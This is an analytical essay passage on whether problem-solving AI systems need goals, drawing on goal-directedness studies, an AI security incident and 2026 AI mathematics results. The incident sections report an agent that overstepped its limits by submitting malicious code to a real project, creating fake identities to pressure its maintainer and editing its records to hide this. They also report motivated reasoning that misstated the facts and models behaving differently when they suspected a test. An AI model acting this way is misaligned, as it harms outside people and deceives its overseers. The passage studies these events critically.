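A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Only the second kind of failure suggests weak goal pursuit. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated them by measuring how much of its ability a model uses. Their score is

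goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R_c* − *R*₀),

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the result of acting at random, and *R_c* is the best result possible with the model's measured abilities. A score of 0 means that the model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it used everything it had.

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. To find out how well each model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would have chosen with errors of that size. A model's score is the height its real towers gain over a random pair, divided by the height the simulated towers gain. With five blocks,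 for example, a random pair averages 15 centimetres and the two tallest average 17.5. If a model measures well enough to reach 17.3 but builds towers that average 16.5, its score is 1.5 divided by 2.3, or about 0.65.

Models also had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and sometimes to build the towers. While they were building, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each update had a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

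Most of the eight models, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't make full use of their abilities. They fell furthest short when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still didn't use all of its ability.

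This gives critics some support, because models that could have done better did not put full effort into even an assigned goal. The models' ranking by effort was also fairly consistent across tasks and only weakly related to how well they performed, which would be surprising if ability and wanting were the same thing. But these tasks involved at most five blocks, so they are a weak test of a claim about long projects.

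The score also measures only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained some of these models to keep their answers short, and a model that stops measuring early could be putting brevity ahead of the tower. This would fit Soares's point that an AI's targets may differ from the ones people give it. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in the spring of 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the results of their own actions, so their findings are weak evidence about later agents.

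### A key that opens nothing

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The model saw a map of a grid with walls and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. On 7 by 7 grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on 15 by 15 grids. Walls made a larger difference, with 100% of moves optimal on open grids and only 67% in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, had no significant effect. This suggests that the model was responding to the goal's location and not to a familiar layout.

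When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial. The researchers then removed the door but left the key in place. The model still picked up the key in 17% of trials, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. In another test, where one of two equally short routes passed a useless key, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

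Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. If so, an association from training was competing with the goal in the prompt. The model ignored the key in most trials where fetching it meant a detour, so it would be wrong to say that collecting keys was a second goal. Still, "coherent" seems too strong a word for an agent that a useless object can distract so easily.

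They also examined whether the model's wrong moves came from a weak goal or from a poor picture of the grid. A classifier trained on the hidden states identified about 70% of the squares. Even on the largest grids, it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% would have been right on the grid the classifier recovered. Some of these matches must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and more than one is often optimal. Still, the result is a reason not to treat every mistake as a lapse in goal pursuit.

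The hidden states also contained some information about future moves. Before the model wrote its reasoning, a decoder could predict its next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. After the reasoning, the decoder became better at predicting the next move and worse at predicting the next five or more. As with any probing result, a decoder can find information that the model doesn't use. Changing the hidden states altered the model's moves only when the researchers changed every layer at once, so they left open whether the model uses this internal map to choose its moves.

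### Whether errors become less coherent on harder tasks

Even if models pursue goals on short tasks, they might become less consistent as tasks get harder. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project connected with Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested this by giving models the same question many times. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

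Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias and a variance of 4. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so it is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. A model pursuing the wrong goal should repeat the same kind of mistake, which would show up as bias.

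Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more their errors came from variance. Harder questions take more reasoning, but this did not fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but no more coherent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones.

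Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise even as the model's answers become more consistent. Suppose a better model reduces the squared bias from 8 to 1 and the variance from 2 to 1. Its total error falls from 10 to 2, but variance's share of the error rises from 20% to 50%. Inconsistent mistakes also don't imply an inconsistent goal, since a beginner at chess may lose every game in a different way while trying to win all of them.

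The tasks also had right answers that matched what the models' training had rewarded. The researchers acknowledge this and worry that bias could come to dominate as models improve when developers reward the wrong thing.

Their explanation of why long tasks produce inconsistent results fits Soares's argument surprisingly well. They point out that variance usually builds up over many steps unless something corrects it. Averaging the answers from many attempts reduced the variance, as theory predicts, but an agent often can't undo an action in the world and try again. If an agent succeeds reliably at long tasks anyway, it probably has some way of noticing when it has gone off course and returning to its target, which is what Soares meant by wanting.

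None of these studies tested a base model, meaning a language model straight after pretraining. Everitt and colleagues use the term "base models" for chat models that have already had post-training. The closest test of pure prediction was another experiment by Hägele and colleagues, who trained small networks only to predict the steps of a program that moves towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. This suggests that prediction can teach goal pursuit when the training data contain nothing else, but ordinary text is very different. These studies therefore can't establish how much goal pursuit a base model has.

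### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026, some trained agents showed far more persistence than anything in these experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had asked agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions. They occurred in 9 of the model's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

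In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the test and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. After someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

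Here the agent kept returning to one target as obstacles appeared, and it treated a person as one of the obstacles. MIRI's argument predicts this behaviour, which is very different from answering a question and stopping.

AISI explains that the agent acted "to complete the task it had been set". The testers had made such behaviour more likely by allowing internet access, switching off the safety filters that normally block dangerous activity, and not specifically forbidding the agent to deceive people. In some runs, faulty instructions also led it to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. But it behaved the same way in runs where it had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge properly. None of the agents tried to break out of the test environment or attack AISI's own systems. That counts slightly against a larger hidden purpose, though an agent with one might have chosen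 to wait.

### A lasting goal or an assigned task

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools to see what would make the model stop. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work because the full record becomes too long to process. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue, and separately asked it about the situation.

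When asked after about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the task. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

An explicit prohibition therefore worked much better than information about harm. This is hard to reconcile with a lasting goal of attacking people, which the model would have had reason to pursue despite the prohibition. By Christiano's test, the behaviour looks mostly controllable. But relying on the prohibition would be seriously risky, because with so few trials the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

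Five of the six other models in the main comparison also continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between what they said and what they did was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons. For instance, it treated ordinary signs that a programmer used AI tools as evidence that the programmer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that would let the attack go ahead. They call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. They suggest that training may have favoured models that believe whatever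 helps them finish, but they lacked the information about training to check. If they are right, this is close to what Christiano expected reward to produce.

They also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Runs in which it tried | Main reason it gave when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
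| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Some of these figures fit Soares's prediction. The rate rose with capability among OpenAI's models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and also from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mainly because it ran into practical barriers or expected to. The later Anthropic models are evidence against the prediction. If they really have learned restraint, developers can build capable agents that respect limits while pursuing a task.

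The later models also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, so they may have behaved well because they thought someone was checking. Mythos 5 mentioned the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret because it stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated.

An agent pursuing its assigned task too far explains the incident better than a lasting goal does. AISI chose the target, the attack was a means of reaching it, and most of Mythos 5's runs contained nothing similar. A lasting goal should survive a change of task, but the replays didn't test this because the researchers changed only the facts and the limits, not the task. They could test it by cancelling the task halfway through, or replacing it with an unrelated one, and seeing whether the agent still went after the maintainer.

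Another possibility is that training gave Mythos 5 a drive to finish whatever task it receives. This drive would last from one task to the next, even though users chose the tasks, and it could sometimes lead the model to break rules. In a later review of Soares's post, Byrnes points out that an AI could want both to complete a long task and to act with integrity, and could choose integrity when the two conflict. Mythos 5 often didn't, although it could usually describe what integrity required.

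The incident therefore weakens the critics' premise, but it doesn't establish the strongest form of the necessity claim, that a system that solves hard problems will have goals of its own. Trained agents do sometimes pursue an outcome through repeated obstacles, so critics can no longer describe them all as systems that answer and stop. The evidence that they pursue outcomes nobody gave them is much weaker. But an agent can treat people, such as the maintainer, as obstacles even when somebody else chose its goal.

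## The reply that the problems were not new enough

Pessimists can also reply that the necessity claim is about problems that are new as well as hard. On this view, models succeed when a solution resembles something in their training data. A problem that requires a new idea has no such solution, so success on familiar problems is no evidence about it. If this is right, a model could solve thousands of hard but familiar problems without searching for plans or having goals, and that would not refute the necessity claim.

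Some of the puzzle results described earlier support this reply, since Claude did much better on the Tower of Hanoi than on river-crossing puzzles, which are probably rarer on the web. Other results are evidence against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, solved nearly as many planning tasks after researchers replaced every name in them with a random string.

To test the reply fairly, someone has to judge how familiar a problem is before a model solves it. Afterwards, almost any problem can be made to look familiar, because the solution shows which earlier results it used. The word "shallow" caused the same trouble in the 2021 dialogue between Yudkowsky and Ngo.

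### What "new" can mean

A problem can be new simply because nobody has written down that case. There are about 10^80 ways to choose two 40-digit numbers, so almost none of their sums appear in any text, yet a pupil who knows how to carry can work out any of them. A problem of this kind is an unseen instance, and solving one shows only that a model has learned a rule instead of memorizing answers.

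An unsolved problem is one to which nobody has published a solution. This is a much higher standard, but a problem can meet it even if little of its solution has to be new. Perhaps few people tried to solve it, or the solution needed two existing results from fields whose members don't read each other's papers.

The most demanding kind of new problem is one whose solution needs a concept that nobody has had. For centuries, mathematicians looked for a formula that would solve equations containing *x*⁵, as the school formula solves those containing *x*². Around 1830, Évariste Galois explained which equations have such a formula by studying how their solutions can be exchanged with each other. This was the beginning of group theory, and nobody could have found the explanation by looking through earlier formulas. But Joseph-Louis Lagrange had studied rearrangements of the solutions 60 years before,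 so it isn't obvious where a new combination of old ideas ends and a new concept begins.

A proof with no new concept can still be very far from anything in the training data. Suppose a mathematician knows 10,000 techniques and a theorem needs five of them in the right order. The mathematician still has to choose among 10^20 possible sequences, only a tiny fraction of which appear in the literature.

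Models have solved unseen problems for years, so the reply is false if "new" just means unseen. The serious versions of the reply are about unsolved problems and missing concepts, and pessimists proposed a test for each.

### The concession about the ABC Conjecture

The ABC Conjecture concerns whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* that have no common factor and satisfy *a* + *b* = *c*. It relates *c* to *r*, the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. Usually *r* is larger than *c*. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so *r* is 210. Exceptions occur when the numbers are divisible by high powers of small primes. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so *r* is only 30, and *c* is about *r*^1.43. According to the conjecture, for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many triples have *c* larger than *r* raised to that exponent.

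In 2021, Yudkowsky allowed that a shallow system might prove this conjecture by storing a vast number of patterns and searching through combinations of them until something worked. Such a system would lack the deeper skill that he thought also makes a mind good at pursuing outcomes in the world.

Because of this concession, much of the later evidence doesn't count against his view. But if a shallow system can prove the ABC Conjecture, a problem's fame and age no longer indicate that solving it takes the deeper skill, and pessimists need some other way to recognise the problems that require it. A system that succeeds through depth of search is also still searching, so his concession fits the weaker version of the necessity claim, that search must happen somewhere but the solver need not have goals.

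### Training a model on old text

In a comment, Soares proposed testing for missing concepts by training a model only on text written up to 1990 and seeing whether it comes up with ideas that people had later.

Fermat's Last Theorem would be a suitable problem. By 1990, Ken Ribet had shown that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, curves given by equations such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2. A few years later, Andrew Wiles proved enough of the conjecture to establish the theorem. A model with a 1990 cut-off could know that proving the conjecture would prove the theorem, but not how Wiles did it. Factoring large numbers quickly with a quantum computer would be another suitable problem. Physicists had described quantum computers in the 1980s, but Peter Shor did not find his method until 1994.

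The test is valuable because it fixes what counts as new before anyone sees the model's answers, but it is hard to run well. A reissued book may have a modern introduction that contains later knowledge, and asking about factoring on a quantum computer already gives away that there is something to find. And if a model proposes 10,000 ideas and someone who knows Shor's algorithm picks out the one that resembles it, the judge has done much of the search.

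Researchers have built models with early cut-offs, but only small ones. Talkie, which Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released in 2026, has 13 billion weights and was trained on English text published before 1931. When shown examples of programs in Python, a language that appeared 60 years after its cut-off, it could write a few very simple programs, mostly single lines or small changes to the examples. This is impressive as a test of unseen instances, but Talkie did not rediscover an idea. We wouldn't expect it to, since a model of this size trained on modern text doesn't make discoveries either. A much larger model with a 1990 cut-off would lack nearly everything written on the internet, so a failure might only show that it had too little training text.

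Developers can avoid most of these difficulties by moving the cut-off to the present and giving a model problems that nobody has solved. The training data then can't contain a leaked solution, and judges can't recognise the right answer from memory. However, nobody knows beforehand which of the problems require a new concept.

### 722 papers in one day

OpenAI ran something close to this test in 2026. In May, one of its unreleased models disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) calls this the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. In September, the company solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, one of the seven Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. On October 6, it released 722 papers on 372 open problems.

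Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analysed the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. The model had fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Proofs for 42% came with a complete version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a system can sometimes find by trying one object after another. Most were general proofs, which have to cover every case.

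One of the papers settles Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which is whether a single procedure can decide if any given equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for solutions in whole numbers. They hoped to extend that result to fractions by using a certain kind of formula to define the whole numbers within the fractions, but nobody could find such a formula. The model's 62-page proof works without one, by a method that was not in the training text, although the text did include the obstacle and the failed approach.

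According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of them came from a single prompt to a single agent, so nobody gave hints along the way in those cases.

The best argument for the pessimists' reply is the failure rate. The model fully solved only about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave it. Perhaps these were the ones closest to the existing literature, and the rest needed ideas that the model couldn't supply. This is a reasonable hypothesis, and mathematicians could test it by ranking a new set of problems according to how much new thinking each seems to need, before giving them to a model. Until someone does this, we won't know whether the model's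 failures have anything to do with novelty. Some problems may simply need longer proofs than it can manage in three hours.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann posed a hypothesis about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers. Its zeros, the points where it equals 0, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis is that they are all on the line down the middle, at 1/2. If so, a standard formula for the number of primes below *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*.

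Before October 2026, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a sliver of the strip that narrows towards nothing. One of OpenAI's papers proved that there are none to the right of 7/8, which limits the error in the formula to roughly *x*^(7/8). For the primes below 10^24, of which there are about 1.8 × 10^22, that allows an error of around 10^21, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The full hypothesis would limit the error to around 10^12. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who called the 7/8 result an intermediate one that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". They also report that the paper describes its contribution modestly, as making two existing methods compatible.

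The full hypothesis was widely expected to remain unproved for much longer. Terence Tao, one of the most respected living mathematicians, had said in March that proving it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously separate areas. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that in October Tao still thought it was beyond current AI and suggested that people and AIs together might make progress around 2050. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it, along with a generalisation to a larger family of functions.

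### Who supplied which idea

Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem. His proof derives from a method Sergei Stepanov used on a version of the hypothesis for function fields, in which polynomials replace whole numbers.

Stepanov's method uses the fact from school algebra that a polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots, even if repeated roots are counted separately. To show that a set of points is small, one builds a polynomial that equals zero at all of them. If its degree is 100, there can be at most 100 points, or at most 10 if it has a tenfold root at each point. The number of times a root repeats is called its multiplicity, and most of the method's strength comes from it. One finds the multiplicity by taking derivatives, since a function with a tenfold root at a point still equals zero there after being differentiated nine times.

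Whole numbers can't be differentiated, so the method seemed to have no counterpart for the original problem. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge wrote that he had started the two of them on combining two very different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, and had guided them to the right situation for applying the combination. This led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain of theta lifts could imitate multiplicity, with each lift standing in for one repetition.

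After that, by his account, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is the length of the chain Claude suggested for controlling a weighted count of the primes up to *X*. It has √*X* lifts, so a count up to a million would use a thousand. He expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians, and said there were tens of such moments. He also admits he has little mastery of the functions involved, so Claude did most of the technical work in that area.

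The timeline, which Claude compiled, begins with OpenAI's release on October 6. Alpöge recognised one argument in the release as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. A result about a special kind of elliptic curve is dated October 9. From around October 19, he and Claude were looking for a counterpart to an equation that gives a short proof in the function-field case, and the next day they settled on the weighted count of primes. At some point they obtained a multiplicity of two, and when further lifts produced more, Alpöge knew they would succeed. The general result is dated November 16, 41 days after the start, although he and Claude had been working together on mathematics for months.

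This account comes from an employee of the company that makes Claude, who says he is paraphrasing Claude's summary in the parts where Claude is the expert. He describes one of the two ideas in the toy setting as new and shocking but doesn't say whether he or Claude had it. Still, his general division of credit is believable because he claims the strategy for himself and credits Claude with the part that mathematicians would admire most. He also says that one of the starting points came from a paper written by another company's AI, so machines had already produced some of the material that he and Claude were building on.

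### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Attempts to have Claude write it out in English had produced more than 250,000 pages, which he thought unfit to publish.

A computer can check a proof that nobody has read, but only if people make sure it is checking the right thing. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds. First, the statement of the hypothesis was correct, since it came from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, where experts had examined it long before. Second, the code compiled without errors for dozens of people. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the code's final theorem exactly matched the one in the library, which rules out making the theorem trivial by redefining a term. Fourth, several checkers written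 in different programming languages accepted the proof, and two of them have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, in which all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of the same proof that passed the same kinds of test. It has about 76,000 lines, which makes it more than 200 times shorter.

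The 17-million-line proof shrank by 99.6% within five days, so most of its text was clumsy writing. The idea that makes the proof work has to fit into what was left. The shorter version matters for the argument about novelty because the original's length alone might have led someone to conclude that the model had solved the problem by checking more cases than a person would have the patience for.

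### Whether the proof contains a new concept

Zador, who says he is not a mathematician, compares the way Claude found the proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov. He argues that every theorem follows from the axioms, so finding a proof means searching a vast tree of possible arguments, and only an AI that has read the literature of every field can search all of them at once. He adds that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. His account is very close to the breadth of memory and depth of search that Yudkowsky described in 2021.

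Breadth is the better supported half of the comparison. Zador had a program sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The steps of the Riemann proof were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between them joined two different fields. Both figures were the highest of the five proofs. They are rough, because the program sorted the steps partly by file name, but number theorists who looked at the proof also had the impression that it was broad. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

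Brute force fits the evidence less well. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or two trillion in three hours. Leech and colleagues estimate that a typical result in OpenAI's October release took between 1 and 20 million tokens. If sketching one candidate argument takes 500 tokens, that allows at most 40,000 candidates, while the example with five techniques had 10^20 possible sequences. A model that finds the right one within 40,000 attempts must already be very good at choosing which arguments to try. These figures are for the October results, and the Riemann proof certainly took far more computing power. But √*X* looks more like a guess by someone who understood what the chain was for than the result of trying every length in turn.

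A pessimist who takes up Zador's comparison also weakens the argument that the problem was familiar. If the proof came from a deep search, then a very hard problem did require search, which supports the weaker version of the necessity claim. But "the model only searched" and "the model only remembered" are different explanations, and accepting either one reduces the need for the other.

Nobody yet understands the proof well enough to say whether it contains a missing concept. *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". The second draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses for steps that the Lean code establishes. In March, Tao had required either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate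 areas. The proof seems to provide such a connection. Its use of a chain of theta lifts as a substitute for differentiating whole numbers might one day lead to a new type of mathematics, just as exchanging the solutions of an equation turned out to be more than a trick.

### What remains of the reply

The reply no longer holds for unsolved problems. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for 167 years, and many of the best number theorists had tried to prove it. Almost no one thought it was nearly solved. Mowshowitz records that a week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus put the likely date of a solution at 2035. Someone also asked Claude for the chance that an effort of this kind would succeed within 40 days, and it answered 0.05%.

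One could still say that the problem was easier than people thought. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that Soares accepted this and added that far more efficient AI algorithms may also turn out to be easier to find than expected. This is a good answer to anyone who finds the suggestion comforting, but it also creates a problem for the claim that hard problems require plan search. If even the Riemann hypothesis can turn out to have been easy, no one can tell in advance which problems are hard enough to require plan search, and the claim can't be tested on any problem until that problem has been solved.

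The reply can still be made as a claim about missing concepts, with the uncertainty just described. Some people have extended it from solving problems to posing questions. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) says a fellow researcher told him that AI cannot be truly creative because it has never come up with a question on the level of the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström answered that a question takes years to acquire that kind of prestige, and that the best models have been doing research-level mathematics for less than a year. Posing good questions may well be a separate skill. But the necessity claim is about solving problems, so a model that can solve them but not pose good questions still bears on it.

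Pessimists have stronger arguments about the circumstances of these successes than about the novelty of the problems. One is that a computer can check a proof. A model working in Lean gets feedback on its mistakes at every step, and developers can use the same signal in training. A scientist running a laboratory for a year gets slow, ambiguous answers, and an entrepreneur may never learn why a company failed. This difference is an important limit on what mathematics can show, but it is a separate objection from novelty, since a problem can be both checkable and entirely new. It supports the view, described earlier, that only open-ended action in the world requires plan search.

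A mathematician also guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge chose the problem, recognised the useful argument in OpenAI's paper and decided which setting to work in, so he did some of the search for a plan himself. The October results partly answer this objection, because most of them came from one prompt and a few hours of computing. But OpenAI's model, which worked alone, may have solved those problems because they were within its reach, whereas people had singled out the problem that Alpöge and Claude worked on beforehand. The evidence would be much more convincing if a model proved a theorem of that standing from a single prompt. The closest example so far is the paper on zeros beyond 7/8, which OpenAI did not produce by its standard procedure.

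The third is that none of these systems was a base model. OpenAI used what it calls an internal frontier model, and Claude has also had a lot of post-training. Long proofs may be possible only because models were rewarded for checkable answers, so these results are weak evidence about what predicting text can do by itself. That weakens the critics' argument, but again for a reason unrelated to whether the problems were new.

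### Good news or a warning sign

Yudkowsky no longer relies on the reply for mathematics. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he said that after earlier results one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thought the Riemann hypothesis was different because people had named it in advance, over three decades, as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including making better AI. He compared the proof to a private company's announcement that it had produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Such uranium isn't suitable for weapons, but the process that made it may soon enrich it further.

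Josh Snider's *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson. Snider accepts that AI will soon make similar leaps in AI research but denies that the proof makes catastrophe more likely. He thinks it shows that superhuman research arrived before broad autonomy in the real world, an order he considers lucky because companies are training their models for both. He describes Claude as trustworthy and hard-working enough to leave alone on a computer for weeks. He thinks Alpöge wouldn't have noticed if Claude had declared the problem too difficult or talked him into an easier one, but Snider would expect to have heard about it if Claude had broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution. He concludes that an AI could be capable enough to do safety research for us and still lack "broad desires to do things in the real world".

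If Snider is right, this is the best counterexample so far to the strongest version of the necessity claim, that a system that solves hard, new problems will have goals of its own. But he has little evidence that Claude had no such goals. Alpöge published the code and a short statement but not the record of what Claude did, so Snider is relying mainly on the absence of reported misbehaviour. That is common even with models that sometimes behave badly. Most of Mythos 5's runs in the British government's test in July contained no unauthorised actions, and anyone who saw only those runs would have found them reassuring.

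The tenacity that Snider admires also helps his case less than he suggests. A system that keeps returning to the same theorem through weeks of failed approaches wants to prove it in Soares's sense, so Claude's persistence fits Soares's prediction about long tasks. But it doesn't show that Claude was pursuing any goal other than the one Alpöge had given it.

One commenter on Snider's post asked what he meant by broad real-world autonomy and how research differed from it, unless he was thinking of robots. This is a fair objection to his claim about the order of events, because Mythos 5 had already acted in the real world when it attacked a software project four months before Alpöge's announcement.

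Another commenter, writing as Random Developer, thought the proof is good news only if there is a solution for safety research to find. If making a superintelligent AI reliably safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, an AI that can do the proof might also be able to solve the safety problem. If safety is much harder, or impossible, the same AI would still be very good at helping to build more powerful systems, and people would face the danger sooner with no better protection. The commenter suspected that safety is much harder or impossible, and favoured a pause.

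Much of this disagreement is not about whether Claude has goals. Yudkowsky's warning would hold even if Claude wanted nothing, because a company can use an obedient AI researcher to build a less obedient successor. His comparison to uranium doesn't depend on goals either. Snider can therefore be right about the model that proved the theorem without having answered the warning about later models.

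## The reply that the models borrow their planning from people

Pessimists also argue that language models can solve hard problems without seeming to have goals because people already did the searching. A programmer spends a night testing explanations for a fault, finds the right one and posts it on a forum. A model that learned from the post can give the answer in seconds, and someone who watches only the model won't see the programmer's search. On this view, solving the problem did require a search for plans, which the programmer carried out.

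People's writing contains both finished plans and examples of people planning, and a model could learn from either. The recent results in mathematics seem to count against the models having borrowed finished plans, since nobody had written down the proofs, but the models could still have learned how to plan from the examples.

### Finished plans and the skill of planning

Suppose a café's accounts program checks its sales records against the money in the till each month, and it reports that its total for June is £40 too low. The program goes through the days of the month with the Python expression range(1, 30), which stops at 29. Someone asks a model to fix it. The model writes that a time-zone error may be putting late sales on the wrong day, in which case all the missing sales would be from late in the evening. It checks the records and finds missing sales from every hour of 30 June. It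 then writes that the program may be stopping a day early, which would explain exactly these missing sales. Adding £40 by hand would correct June but leave July wrong, so the model changes the program to run to the last day of each month.

This reads like a record of plan search, with candidates, predicted results and a choice between them, but a model could also produce it from stored plans. Forums have many posts about totals that are slightly too low, and perhaps the writers often blame time zones first and then find a loop that stops one step short. A model that had learned this pattern would mention time zones because such posts usually include a false start, and it would give the loop as the cause whatever the records contained.

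Alternatively, the model may have learned how to plan. A careful programmer who has looked at the records will write different things depending on whether they match the prediction, so a model can predict the next sentence better if it makes the same comparison. The model would then have dropped the time-zone explanation because of the mismatch, and imitating a planner would have involved actual planning.

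Changing the facts would help to show whether a model has stored plans or has learned to plan. If the program were written in an invented language in which a range includes its last number, the same loop would be correct. If only late-evening sales were then missing, a model with stored plans would probably "repair" the loop anyway, while a model that had learned to plan would keep the time-zone explanation. Byrnes, who thinks that models get nearly all their ability from pretraining, discussed a similar case in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira. He said that if he spent a year inventing a strange programming language and put none of it online, he would expect Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to be worse at using it than he was.

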